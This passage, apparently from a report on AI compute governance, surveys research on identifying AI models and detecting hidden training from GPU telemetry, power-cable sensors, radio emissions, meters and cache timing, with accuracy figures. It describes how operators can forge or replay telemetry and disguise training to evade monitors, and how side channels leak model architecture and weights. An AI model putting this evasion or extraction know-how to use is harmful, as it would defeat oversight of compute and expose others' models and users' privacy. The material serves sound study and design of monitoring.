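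In a June 2026 paper, Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave distinguishes families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy, but that collecting its 24 counters adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time. Anyone chatting with a model that normally produces 20 tokens per second would immediately notice it slow to about 1.5 tokens per second at the low end of that range, or to one token every 2.7 seconds at the high end.

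Most of the delay comes from the profiler, Nsight Compute, which Nvidia designed for debugging individual kernels, not for continuous monitoring. The slowdown matters less if somebody checks a model briefly and with the owner's agreement. The software tracing of llama.cpp in the previous section slowed text generation by no more than 4%, but it recorded which operations the runtime requested, without the detailed counters from an Nvidia card.

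### Telling training from everything else

Rahman and Tajdari avoided the slowdown by using only the nine telemetry readings, but they asked a much less specific question, whether the processor was training a network. They recorded 1,404 runs of AI and other work, totalling about 117 hours of processor time. From each 30-second window of readings they calculated 166 features, such as the average power draw, how fast memory use was rising, and whether the power rose and fell in a regular cycle.

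The classifier had an overall accuracy of 98.2%. Its recall was 98.9%, so it missed about one in 90 of the windows that contained training. Its false-positive rate was 3.06%, so it wrongly flagged about one in 33 of the windows that didn't. These rates are per window of time, not per computer. The windows overlap, so an hour of chatting with a model produces about 240 of them, and at the average rate the classifier would wrongly flag about seven. In practice the errors would probably be concentrated in particular programs, so some users would see none and others would see many.

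The classifier needs readings taken over time, because a snapshot can be misleading. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training setups on an H100 NVL, another data-centre card, and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, or 35.3%, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A language model reading a long prompt does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, much as training does. It spends most of its time waiting for memory only once it starts to write an answer, so readings from both phases give a classifier more information.

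Accuracy fell as low as 43% on the hardest disguised workloads. Ansari also warns that such classifiers work only while training and inference use the hardware differently, and that the two may become more alike over time.

### From one card to another

Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers, trained on a single consumer card, often failed on data-centre chips, mainly because the same reading can mean different things on different hardware. Five gigabytes of data nearly fills the six gigabytes of memory on a laptop RTX 4050 but takes up less than 3% of the 192 gigabytes on a B200 data-centre chip. Reading 113 gigabytes per second, as in the Qwen example, would use about 30% of the memory speed that Qiu and colleagues measured on their MacBook Pro, but about 2% of the memory speed of an H200 NVL, another data-centre card.

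The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether power draw is above a certain number of watts. A threshold that separates training from gaming on a laptop may be lower than the power a data-centre chip draws for almost any task.

Training on data from many cards forces the classifier to rely on patterns that hold across all of them, such as regular cycles in power use. Rahman and Tajdari also removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the part of the classifier that separates training from inference. Fadel Argerich and colleagues accounted for differences between cards by predicting power as a share of each card's limit. Their median error was 3.4% on fully loaded cards that were not in their training data.

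The results for the three consumer cards were unexpectedly good:

| Card | Trained on other runs from the same card | Trained only on the eight other types of card |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 (laptop) | 95.14% | 100% |
| RTX 5080 | 99.93% | 100% |
| RTX 5090 | 97.57% | 100% |

The classifier did better on the laptop card after training only on other hardware than after training on the laptop card. The card has 6 gigabytes of memory and can run only a limited range of work, so its recordings probably contain too few kinds of example. This is encouraging for monitoring home computers, because it wouldn't require recordings from every model of card on sale.

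But pooling only fixes the kinds of differences that appear in the pooled data. All nine processors were Nvidia models from generations released since 2020, and the researchers leave AMD, Huawei and Google chips to future work. Their collection of programs also lacks some kinds of work, such as servers that answer many users at once. A classifier can misjudge work missing from its training data even if that data covers plenty of hardware.

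### Who controls the readings

All these methods assume that the reported numbers are genuine, and on an unmodified machine they generally are. Rahman and Tajdari checked the RTX 5080's reported power against a meter at the wall socket, and the two readings rose almost watt for watt during ordinary work.

However, a monitoring program gets these numbers through a driver and a library on the owner's computer, and an owner with full control of the computer can change what they report. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that counters on current graphics processors can be "reset, forged, or suppressed by a privileged host". They note that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed record of what it has done. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that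 software could also replay old readings from permitted work while something else runs, and that no improvement to the classifier would detect this. They propose tamper-resistant readings and an inspector-owned probe on the power cable.

Telemetry is more dependable when the user doesn't control the machine. An employee without administrator rights can't easily alter the driver on a company laptop, so the employer can reasonably trust the driver's readings.

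The operating system can also block access to the readings, which limits apps that spy on a model as much as apps that check it. In *Architectural Whispers*, Nazari, Fang and colleagues (2024) got around such restrictions by timing a program of their own instead of using telemetry. They ran it on Intel and AMD processors that had reached their power limit, where one program's heavy work slows down the others. With administrator rights, they identified the families of known models with up to 96% accuracy, and their accuracy for unfamiliar members of those families was 89%.

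Monfared and colleagues suggest another way to avoid relying on the chip's own reports. A remote checker would send the graphics processor a calculation that takes a predictable time, and a late answer would suggest that the processor was busy with something else. They tried several kinds of calculation, including large matrix multiplications and tests of whether data was in the card's own memory. The method needs no trusted hardware, but the calculations themselves use power and processor time. A late answer also shows only that the card is busy, not which model it is running.

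## Can a model be recognised from its power draw or radio emissions?

An owner who controls a computer can change the readings its driver reports. A sensor beside the power cable can measure the current the chip draws, and an antenna across the room can pick up the radio waves it gives off, without relying on the driver. Researchers have used such sensors to detect hidden training on a data-centre chip and to work out the architecture of networks running on consumer graphics cards, though recovering the weights is much harder.

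### Why the signal follows the layers

Much of a busy processor's power goes into switching transistors, and different instructions switch different numbers of them. Multiplying two large matrices keeps most of a graphics processor's cores working at once, while adding two lists of numbers is lighter work and finishes sooner. The processor usually finishes one step of a network before it starts the next, so the current drops during the brief idle period between steps. Plotted over time, the current looks like a row of separate blocks. The height and length of each block depend on the kind of step and its size.

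Current in a graphics card's power cable produces a magnetic field that a sensor can pick up without touching the wire. This field weakens quickly with distance, but radio waves travel further. The card's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly give off radio waves, and heavier memory traffic changes their strength. The strength therefore varies with the sequence of layers being run, much as the strength of an AM radio signal varies with the sound it carries.

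To disguise these signals, an owner would have to change what the chip does, which can slow the work. When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference in four ways, the disguised runs trained 28% to 69% more slowly than ordinary ones. An observer would have to get a sensor close enough and make sure nobody interferes with it. An inspector might arrange that in a data centre by agreement, but in a home it would take either the owner's consent or covert surveillance, which raises legal questions that belong in the discussion of privacy.

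### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

For *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. When the example copy of Qwen3.5-9B writes 20 tokens a second, a sensor this fast would take about 73 readings each time a layer runs.

The researchers recorded the signal from 500 networks and labelled the recordings using a log of which step ran when. A classifier trained on these examples could assign each moment of a new recording to a type of step, such as a convolution. Other small networks estimated each layer's settings, including its width. A final calculation adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

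On an Nvidia Titan V, a high-end card from 2017, the classifier labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly, and most of its mistakes involved short or rare steps. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 test networks. Across all 64, the reconstructions needed an average of about 12 steps added, removed or changed for every 100 in the real network. Since 40 needed no correction, the other 24 must have averaged about 31 per 100.

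Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers involved. They also rebuilt seven image networks from their magnetic signals and trained the rebuilt versions from scratch on the same pictures. The ResNet-101 rebuilt from the Titan V's signal was right on 91.91% of test pictures, compared with 91.58% for the original, which is good evidence that the method had recovered a workable architecture. The sensor had not recovered any weights, so the rebuilt networks needed training, and their weights would have been different from the originals.

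A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 labelled about 94.5% of readings correctly on another GTX 1080 in a different computer. Accuracy could be much lower on a card unlike those used for training. When the researchers trained on five cards and tested on a sixth, accuracy was 93.9% for a GTX 1080, where the training cards included two other versions of the 1080, but 61.3% for the older GTX 960. With all six cards in the training data, accuracy was between 88.6% and 96.5%. The researchers used the same versions of the operating system, Nvidia software and neural-network framework throughout.

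Several of the study's conditions don't match home use. The networks were image classifiers and older recurrent networks, not transformers, the design behind current language models. The observer had to know the input size to recover the layer settings, and the card had to process many inputs at once (64 to 96 pictures for typical image networks) to produce a clear signal. Maia and colleagues suggest processing one picture at a time as a defence. Someone chatting with a model at home sends one question at a time, although a 9-billion-weight language model requires far more work per input than a small image network. The study didn't measure whether that extra work would make up for processing only one input at a time.

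Light use of the graphics processor by other programs had little effect on accuracy, but once they occupied 45% to 50% of it, the classifier got fewer than half the readings right. A game running alongside the model could easily use that much. The sensor also can't detect which step's output feeds which later step, so unnecessary steps mixed into a network can make the reconstruction wrong even when the classifier labels every one correctly.

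The sensor has to sit beside the cable, which in a desktop computer normally runs inside the case. Laptops and phones usually feed the graphics chip through the circuit board, so they have no such cable. An examiner who has already opened a machine can often read the model file instead, which is faster and identifies the model much more precisely. The magnetic method would be most useful when a computer is running a model but the examiner can't unlock its disk.

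### An antenna across the room

In February 2026, *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, described ModelSpy, a system that does not need access to the cable. It uses a radio receiver and an antenna that together fit in a backpack. In the standard tests, the antenna was a metre from the computer. The researchers tested ModelSpy on five consumer graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti.

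Radio signals at that distance are noisy, and collecting enough labelled recordings would take a long time. So the researchers first trained their reconstruction software on memory traffic, which they could record and label automatically on their own cards with an Nvidia profiler. Memory traffic and the radio signal rise and fall together, so training on one helped with the other. They used memory recordings from 2,300 networks, then radio recordings from 260 more, and tested the software on another 260 networks it had not seen. Across the whole collection, the networks had between 2 and 152 layers.

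ModelSpy reached 97.6% accuracy on layer structure and 94.0% on layer settings, such as layer width or filter size. The 97.6% is the share of moments in the recording that the software assigned to the right type of layer, not the share of networks it got completely right. Layers that take longer to run count for more, so a network that spends 90% of its time in convolutions would score 90% even if the software called everything a convolution. Maia and colleagues' edit measure gives a better idea of the errors. ModelSpy needed about 14 corrections per 100 steps on average, with about 9 for variants of the language model BERT and 20 for ResNet-101. The Maia method, applied to the same distant radio signals, needed 49.

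The results depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Moments labelled with the right layer type |
|---|---|
| Standard set-up, RTX 3060 Ti | 97.1% |
| Concrete wall in between | 96.1% |
| Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer | 88.4% |
| Antenna five metres away | At least 86.7% |
| Antenna seven metres away | 42.3% |
| Trained on networks in PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% |
| Trained on one card, tested on another of the same generation | About 92% (RTX 30 series), 86% (RTX 40 series) |
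| Trained on one card, tested on another generation | 70.5% |

Xiao and colleagues report a working range of up to six metres. In a preliminary test, a larger dish antenna worked from more than ten metres. That is far enough to reach a computer from the next room, or possibly from the flat next door.

Walls affected recognition less than the software framework did. PyTorch and TensorFlow use different kernels for the same layer, so the same network gives off a different signal in each. Training the recogniser on signals from both frameworks restored accuracy to about 95% or better. Xiao and colleagues did not test llama.cpp, which has its own kernels, or quantized models, whose signals would probably differ from those of the originals.

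The paper includes a recording of a card running Llama, and the repeating pattern of layers is visible in the plots. However, the paper gives no accuracy figure for reconstructing Llama. As with the magnetic sensor, the test networks processed large batches, between 64 and 784 inputs at a time.

Language models should be easier to measure because they repeat similar computations many times. The 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B have nearly the same dimensions, and the model runs all of them for every token. At 20 tokens a second, an observer could record 38,400 layer runs in a minute. Averaging the recordings would largely cancel out random errors, but not a consistent bias, such as one caused by unfamiliar software. The estimated dimensions also wouldn't have to be exact, because the observer could compare them with those of known models. For example, a rough estimate could distinguish Qwen3.5-9B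 from the much narrower Qwen3.5-4B.

But even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't tell a model from its fine-tuned versions, because ModelSpy, as Xiao and colleagues say, recovers only architecture.

### Do the weights leak too?

Weights affect the signal very slightly. When a processor replaces one stored number with another, the energy it uses depends on how many bits change, so weights of 0.25 and −0.5 can produce tiny differences in emissions even though they take up the same number of bytes. One recording is far too noisy to show this, but with very many recordings and known inputs, researchers can test which candidate value for a weight best explains the variations.

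Earlier researchers had recovered weights this way from the general-purpose cores of a graphics processor. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Tensor Cores, the specialised units that Nvidia added for multiplying matrices and that language models rely on heavily. These units do many calculations at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single weight. The researchers therefore modelled the combined energy of a group of calculations that share the same weights.

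Their main experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots, running a two-layer image network with a probe held right above the bare chip. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, using on the order of 100,000 recordings or more for each weight. The example Qwen model has about 31 million times as many weights as that layer.

Horvath and colleagues also tested a consumer card, an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with over a billion weights. With the antenna a metre away and a pane of glass in between, they collected 2 million recordings and tried to work out one weight in each of three matrices. They assumed they already knew the seven neighbouring weights, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This shows that weights can affect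 radio emissions picked up a metre away, but the researchers describe the attack as not yet practical.

Identifying an open-weight model might need much less than this. An observer who suspected a particular model could download its weights and check whether the emissions fitted those weights better than a fine-tuned relative's, combining the evidence from many weights at once. Horvath and colleagues did not try this. It would still require a great many recordings, and the observer would need to know what text the model was processing, which someone outside a home normally wouldn't.

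The same recordings gave away some simpler information. Each new token showed up as a separate pass through the model, so an observer could count how many tokens the model had written and use the rate as a rough clue to its size. (Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work that reconstructed users' text from the physical signals of mixture-of-experts models, which matters mainly for privacy.)

### Training, inference or something else

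Other researchers have tried to identify only the kind of work a chip is doing, rather than the network's architecture. Their experiments used an H200 NVL, a data-centre processor, so their results apply less to home hardware than those of the radio experiments do.

Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe around the H200's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights, during training and inference, and 25 other kinds of work, such as sorting and copying data. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though the test models were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 55%.

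Training is recognisable because it has more phases than inference, which only runs the network forward. Training also works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which leaves the arithmetic units underused and produces a noticeable dip in the current. The classifier used the rhythm of the current and the shape of its changes but not its overall level, so a card that draws more power would not automatically look different.

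In this result, the classifier identified the type of workload. It did well on new models because it relied on features that training runs share regardless of the model. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test whether it could tell Llama from Qwen, and features that carry over well between models are probably poor for telling them apart.

It also isn't clear how well the 97% applies to ordinary chat. During inference in these recordings, the models read batches of text but never wrote answers, and writing loads a chip differently from reading.

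When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised the training, a classifier that had learned from other disguises detected it at least 99% of the time for three of their four methods. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. They calibrated the rule to add no false alarms on their own ordinary recordings, so it is less certain how many it would add on other people's.

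### Comparing a chip with its own recordings

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach to the same kind of chip, in which the operator first states what work the chip will do. An inspector records the current while the chip does that work, and software trained on those recordings flags any later recording that looks different. The software needs no examples of forbidden work, and someone trying to hide model training would have to imitate the permitted work closely.

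The permitted work was generating tokens, reading prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson used one language model with 168 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as Qwen3.5-9B. The software checked the current in five-second windows. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the idle windows and 0.6% of the token-generation windows. The latter were two windows out of 340, each the first of its run.

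A monitor based on the same software raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training among token generation, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the false alarm occurred, so the test included less than half an hour of token generation. The monitor raised no false alarms during that time, but this is still consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 per hour of token generation.

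The recordings also have to cover all the chip's normal activity. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A harder fault to notice is training getting into the recordings. The software can then come to treat training as permitted, so the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on ordinary work. In a smaller experiment, software given recordings from a few minutes of one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

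An alarm means only that the chip is doing something that is not in the recordings. When Kimpson ran non-AI work that the operator had not declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That is the correct response under an agreement that requires the operator to declare everything. On a home computer the monitor would be useless, because nobody declares in advance that they will edit a video or play a new game. The method might suit a device with one fixed job, such as a security camera that always runs the same network.

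Kimpson's experiment can't show whether a signature recorded from one model would reveal a switch to another, such as from Qwen3.5-9B to a Llama model, because every AI workload used the same model design.

The study did test two versions of a classifier published by Gargiulo and Kulp on its own recordings. The version trained on disguised examples flagged every window as training when Kimpson's model was reading prompts. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it missed a run in which training shared the chip with inference. Both had been trained on recordings from the type of chip used in the study, so differences in workload and recording set-up were enough to cause these errors.

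### Different work can use the same power

There is a more basic difficulty with power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power draw of a chip as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of arithmetic operations the chip does each second, r is the energy used by each operation, and P₀ is the power that goes on everything else, such as cooling and leakage. A power meter measures only P. Someone who wants to know how much work the chip did has to find F, without knowing r or P₀.

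This is difficult because r varies. In measurements on an A100, an older data-centre chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a roughly 25-fold range. The precision of the numbers had by far the largest effect, and the values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of nearly two. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

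Suppose an A100 uses 219 watts on arithmetic. It would be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 2.19 picojoules per operation, or about 199 trillion at 1.10 picojoules. The chip can run at either rate, and the power meter reading is the same for both.

The researchers wanted to know how much extra work a dishonest operator could hide this way. They assume that the operator really does the declared work, that the inspector has checked its number format, and that nobody can tamper with the meter. They define β as the largest amount of hidden work that the meter readings can't rule out, as a share of the most work the chip could do in the same period using the declared number format.

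In the worst case β is 1.16, so the power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. β can exceed one because the hidden work may use a lower-precision format that runs twice as fast. Here the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's time, and hidden work filling the other 58% at double speed comes to 1.16. The chip has no time for more than that, so the meter rules out no hidden work that could have fitted on the chip.

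The 1.16 figure is an upper bound. It assumes that every condition favours the operator at once, including declared work that draws as little power as possible and hidden work whose inputs are all zeros, which computes nothing useful. An actual schedule built to avoid detection by the meter hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity, which is still a lot.

β falls as the inspector gets more information. If the inspector knows the chip's clock speed and reruns the declared work on a separate chip to measure how much energy it should use, β drops to about 0.34, assuming the two chips differ only slightly. Assuming that the hidden work resembles one of two realistic language-model layers measured in the study lowers it to 0.071, and ruling out that the chip was cold and idle lowers it to 0.059. An operator could then hide at most about 6% of the chip's capacity, or roughly 85 minutes of full-speed work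 a day.

The 0.059 figure depends on all of those conditions, and the inspector can't yet meet one of them because there is no deployable way to check the clock speed from outside. Without that check, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The experiments also took energy readings from the chip's own counter, which the researchers trusted as a laboratory instrument. A meter on the power feed would add its own uncertainty.

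This analysis is about how much work a chip did, based on total energy. It doesn't contradict the 97% accuracy that Gargiulo and Kulp reported, because they used changes in the current over fractions of a second and ignored its level. Average power is a poor clue for identifying a model, since a large model in a number format that takes little energy to compute with can draw the same power as a smaller model in a format that takes more. The timing of the rises and falls in power is much more informative, but recording it requires a fast sensor close to the chip.

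### What an electricity meter could show

Household electricity meters report slowly and are far from the device. Many smart meters send one total for every 15 or 30 minutes, though some also update a display in the home every few seconds. In half an hour, the example Qwen model could generate 36,000 tokens and run its layers more than a million times in total, and a 30-minute reading would combine all of that into a single number.

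A household's electricity reading also includes the fridge, the lights and the oven. A graphics card drawing 300 watts for half an hour uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours, the same as a 3-kilowatt kettle running for three minutes. Even if a supplier could pick out the computer's share, it might not be able to tell a language model from a demanding game, which can load the card as heavily.

Phones and laptops are even harder to detect with an electricity meter. A phone drawing 5 watts for half an hour uses 0.0025 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an LED bulb uses in the same time. Both can also run a model on battery power and recharge hours later, so the meter might not record the energy use until then.

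A faster meter might do better. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings from about 10 million a second to 38,000. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 cycles a second. A meter would need to take at least 400 readings a second to follow changes that fast. But Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current on the cable feeding the chip. At the wall socket, the computer's power supply has already smoothed out some of the rapid changes, and the processor, screen and fans add changes of their own.

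Slow cycles are the best candidates for detection from further away. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a data centre in which many chips train one network together, alternating between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. The researchers conclude that an outside power meter can detect this rhythm, though less easily than a sensor beside the chip can. A meter needs at least two readings a second to follow a one-second cycle, so half-hourly totals would miss it. A single gaming card has no other chips to exchange results with, so it may not produce such a regular swing.

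A plug-in meter that recorded one computer's power draw every second would capture one of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier used to detect training, but would miss the others, such as memory use. None of these studies tested a classifier using only power draw measured at a wall socket.

Half-hourly meter readings could reveal a machine that runs constantly. A graphics card drawing 300 watts around the clock uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day, close to what many British homes use in total. A supplier could notice the increase, but an electric heater, a cryptocurrency miner or a heated fish tank could equally be the cause.

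## Can another program recognise a model from shared memory and caches?

Programs running on the same computer share its hardware and slow one another down. By measuring these delays, a program can pick up a signal similar to a nearby sensor's, without anyone having to place equipment beside the computer. Researchers have used the delays to work out the architecture of networks they had no permission to inspect. Most of the results come from image networks or data-centre chips, and they depend on conditions that a home computer often doesn't meet.

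### What programs share

A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor that holds copies of recently used data. One program can't read what another has put there, but it can time its own reads. If data it used a moment ago now takes longer to arrive, something else has probably pushed that data out of the cache. The example copy of Qwen3.5-9B would push data out constantly, because its 5.63 gigabytes of weights would fill the 50-megabyte cache of an H100, a data-centre chip, more than 110 times for every token.

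Programs also compete for the memory bus, the connection between a processor and its main memory. In the earlier example, the Qwen model used about 30% of a MacBook Pro's memory bandwidth. A second program copying data as fast as it could would measure a drop in its own copying speed while the model ran.

Programs also share time on a graphics card. By default, an Nvidia card gives each program a turn of up to a couple of milliseconds, and a waiting program can measure how long the others took.

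The operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory but normally lets every program use a clock, so an observer may need no special permissions to time delays in shared memory and caches. Like the processor's own counters, these delays normally reveal a network's structure but not its weights.

*A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, describes an exception in specialised AI chips that save space by not storing zeros. An observer who sees how much data such a chip writes to memory can count the zeros in a layer's results. The observer can then narrow down the possible weights by choosing the network's inputs carefully.

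### Early results from caches and memory traffic

The first cache studies were done on ordinary processors. Most networks spend their time in a few library functions, and two programs that use the same library often share one copy of it in memory, so one program can detect which functions the other has just used. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas) applied this to the function that multiplies matrices. The pattern of calls depends on the dimensions of the matrices, so observing it usually left only a few candidate architectures. DeepRecon monitored calls to TensorFlow functions and compared the sequence of layers with published networks, so it could identify a network only if its architecture was already public.

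*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) worked out the layers of networks running on a graphics card from the time each GPU kernel took and the amount of data it read and wrote. Its recogniser was trained on randomly generated networks, so it had no list of known models to choose from. In tests on well-known image networks running on an Nvidia K40, an old data-centre card, it needed about 2 corrections per 100 layers for VGG19, 7 for ResNet-101 and 14 for the more complicated NASNet. ModelSpy, the radio method in the previous section, needed about 20 for ResNet-101.

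Memory addresses also showed how the layers connected. A running network reads its weights without changing them, but it writes each layer's results to memory and reads them back for a later layer. If one layer reads from an address that another wrote to, the two are connected. This works even if the data is encrypted, as long as the addresses are visible.

DeepSniffer's figures are probably optimistic. The study assumed an observer who could physically access the machine and tap its memory bus, but Hu and colleagues took their readings from the card's own performance counters. When they added random errors of up to 30% to the readings, the average number of corrections rose from 8 to 16 per 100 layers.

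An observer who can see the data itself learns far more. *Hermes Attack* (2020) reconstructed whole models, including the weights, from traffic on the PCIe bus, which connects the main processor to the graphics card. On three Nvidia platforms, the copies were as accurate as the originals. The weights cross the bus when a runtime loads a model onto the card, but recording them requires equipment attached to the bus.

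Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, tested what an observer could learn from the amount of memory traffic alone when both data and addresses were encrypted. They built an AI accelerator on a reprogrammable chip and ran six image networks on it. Their software found 73.9% of the boundaries between layers. It did badly on deep networks with short layers. For ResNet-50, only a third of the boundaries it reported were real. When given the correct boundaries, it identified 95.3% of the layers, compared with 82.6% when it used only each layer's duration.

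Banerjee and colleagues argue that an ordinary program could get the same information by competing for the bus. Their experiment didn't test this, because it used a counter they had added to the accelerator.

### Taking turns on a graphics card

In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues used a program that time-shared a graphics card with the target and read the card's performance counters between turns. According to Liu and colleagues, it recovered the layers and their settings with high accuracy on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card. It also corrected mistakes using the rules that networks normally follow, such as which kinds of layer can come next. The networks were small by current standards, and the program observed them during training.

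*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) did not use the counters. A program's turn on the card ends early if it runs out of work, so turns vary in length. Kim and colleagues repeatedly measured how long the card spent serving the other program and gave the measurements to a classifier. They tested three consumer cards, an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090, while another program trained one of 20 image networks.

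The classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its answers that were right) with recall, was 94.4%. Random guessing among 20 networks would be right 5% of the time. The score barely changed when the networks trained on pictures that were not in the classifier's examples, so the signal came mostly from the network rather than the pictures.

Kim and colleagues chose training because it repeats the same work many times, which gives the observer many chances to measure it. They didn't test inference or language models. A chat model may be harder to recognise this way. At 20 tokens per second, each of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers takes about 1.6 milliseconds, so a turn of about 2 milliseconds would cover more than one layer. If the model kept the card busy throughout, nearly all its turns would be the same length.

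The same method could identify which of 200 websites someone was loading in Chrome, with about 92% accuracy. So the signal isn't specific to neural networks, and an observer needs examples of both models and ordinary activity.

The best evidence on language models comes from *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, also 2026), a study of Multi-Instance GPU, an Nvidia feature that divides a data-centre chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores, cache and memory. On an H100, they found that starting a kernel in one part slightly delayed certain memory reads in the others. One run of the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B started about 19,000 kernels. The time between kernel starts depends on the model, because a large matrix multiplication takes longer than a normalisation step.

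A classifier used three seconds of these delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. The prompts varied, and the models included Llama-3.2 1B. The method also works on an H200, but not on the older A100 and A30, where starting a kernel doesn't cause the delay.

The language-model results concern this partitioning, a data-centre feature that none of the consumer cards tested in these studies has. The results on consumer cards are for image networks during training.

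### Timing a model inside an enclave

Some programs protect a model from the rest of the machine by running it in a trusted execution environment. Intel's version, SGX, places code and data in an enclave that even the operating system can't read. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026) showed that the model's architecture can still leak.

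The operating system can't look inside the enclave, but it decides when the enclave runs. It can interrupt the protected program after almost every instruction and record how long each one took. Many instructions take about the same time, so a single timing reveals little, but a long series is more distinctive. Park and colleagues first matched stretches of the series to functions in the library that runs the network, such as the convolution function. They then looked within each function for shorter blocks of code that reveal its settings. They averaged several runs to reduce noise.

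On randomly generated networks, the method recovered architectures with 97.3% accuracy for the library Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. For Darknet, the functions alone were enough to identify the number and types of layers and several settings with 99.2% accuracy. The method recovered the settings that required the finer analysis with 90.9% accuracy.

This study involves a powerful observer that controls the operating system, can make the network run repeatedly, and can study the exact version of the library beforehand. The method also measures timing on the main processor, so it wouldn't apply directly to a model on a graphics card.

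### What the results depend on

Sharing hardware with a model is the easy part of recognising it on a home computer, because every program the owner starts uses the same memory and usually the same graphics card. An observer in a cloud data centre first has to get onto the right machine.

Knowing the runtime is harder. Cache Telepathy works only if the observer knows how the program multiplies matrices, and Park and colleagues need to know the library's exact version. An observer could study the llama.cpp source code, but people run many versions of it, including ones they compiled themselves.

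Most of the classifiers also need labelled recordings of the models they recognise. Gu and colleagues collected 300 recordings for each language model. Kim and colleagues adjusted their measuring program for each card. Someone observing home computers would face hundreds of combinations of card, driver and runtime, and the profiler results described earlier got much worse even between two cards of the same generation.

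The machine also has to be quiet, or at least predictable. Kim and colleagues tested this on the RTX 4090 by running up to three copies of a small calculation in the background:

| Background programs | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.8% |
| Same number during the examples and the test | 85.9% on average |
| Different numbers | 67.7% on average |
| One during the examples, three during the test | 50.2% |

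They suggest that an observer could check how busy the card is and adapt. That might work for identical background programs, but on a home computer the background is a browser, a video call or a game, and it changes from minute to minute.

Gu and colleagues also found that running extra programs could cut the information in their signal by up to half. They didn't report how often the classifier would then name the wrong model.

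As with the methods in earlier sections, a classifier would most likely give a fine-tuned copy the same name as the original.

### When the model is no secret

Much of the newer research on language models running locally assumes that the observer already knows the model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies these attacks, gives part of the reason in an overview for the blog Computer Architecture Today. Most applications now use a version of an existing model, such as Llama, so finding the architecture often means choosing from a list of known models. However, no existing side channel can recover billions of weights.

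With an open-weight model there is also little reason to try, because anyone can download the weights. The conversation is still private, so researchers have turned to recovering prompts and answers through caches, which concerns privacy more than identification. Knowing the model makes this much easier, since the observer can run the same model and learn what its signals look like. Gu and colleagues did this with GPT-Neo 1.3B and could then determine the exact number of tokens in an answer 97.4% of the time, for answers of 30 to 100 tokens.

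The assumption is reasonable on a computer where other programs can read the folder containing the model's name. But because of it, a high score in one of these studies is no evidence that an observer could have identified the model.

### What an observer gains

An observer who controls the operating system gains very little from shared hardware. An employer with administrative control can hash the model file or trace the runtime, and either identifies the model more precisely than cache timing. The exception is a model in an enclave, where the file may be encrypted on disk and the operating system can't read it in memory. Timing could then give the employer the architecture, though not the weights. As with other monitoring software, an owner with full control of the computer could stop the timing program.

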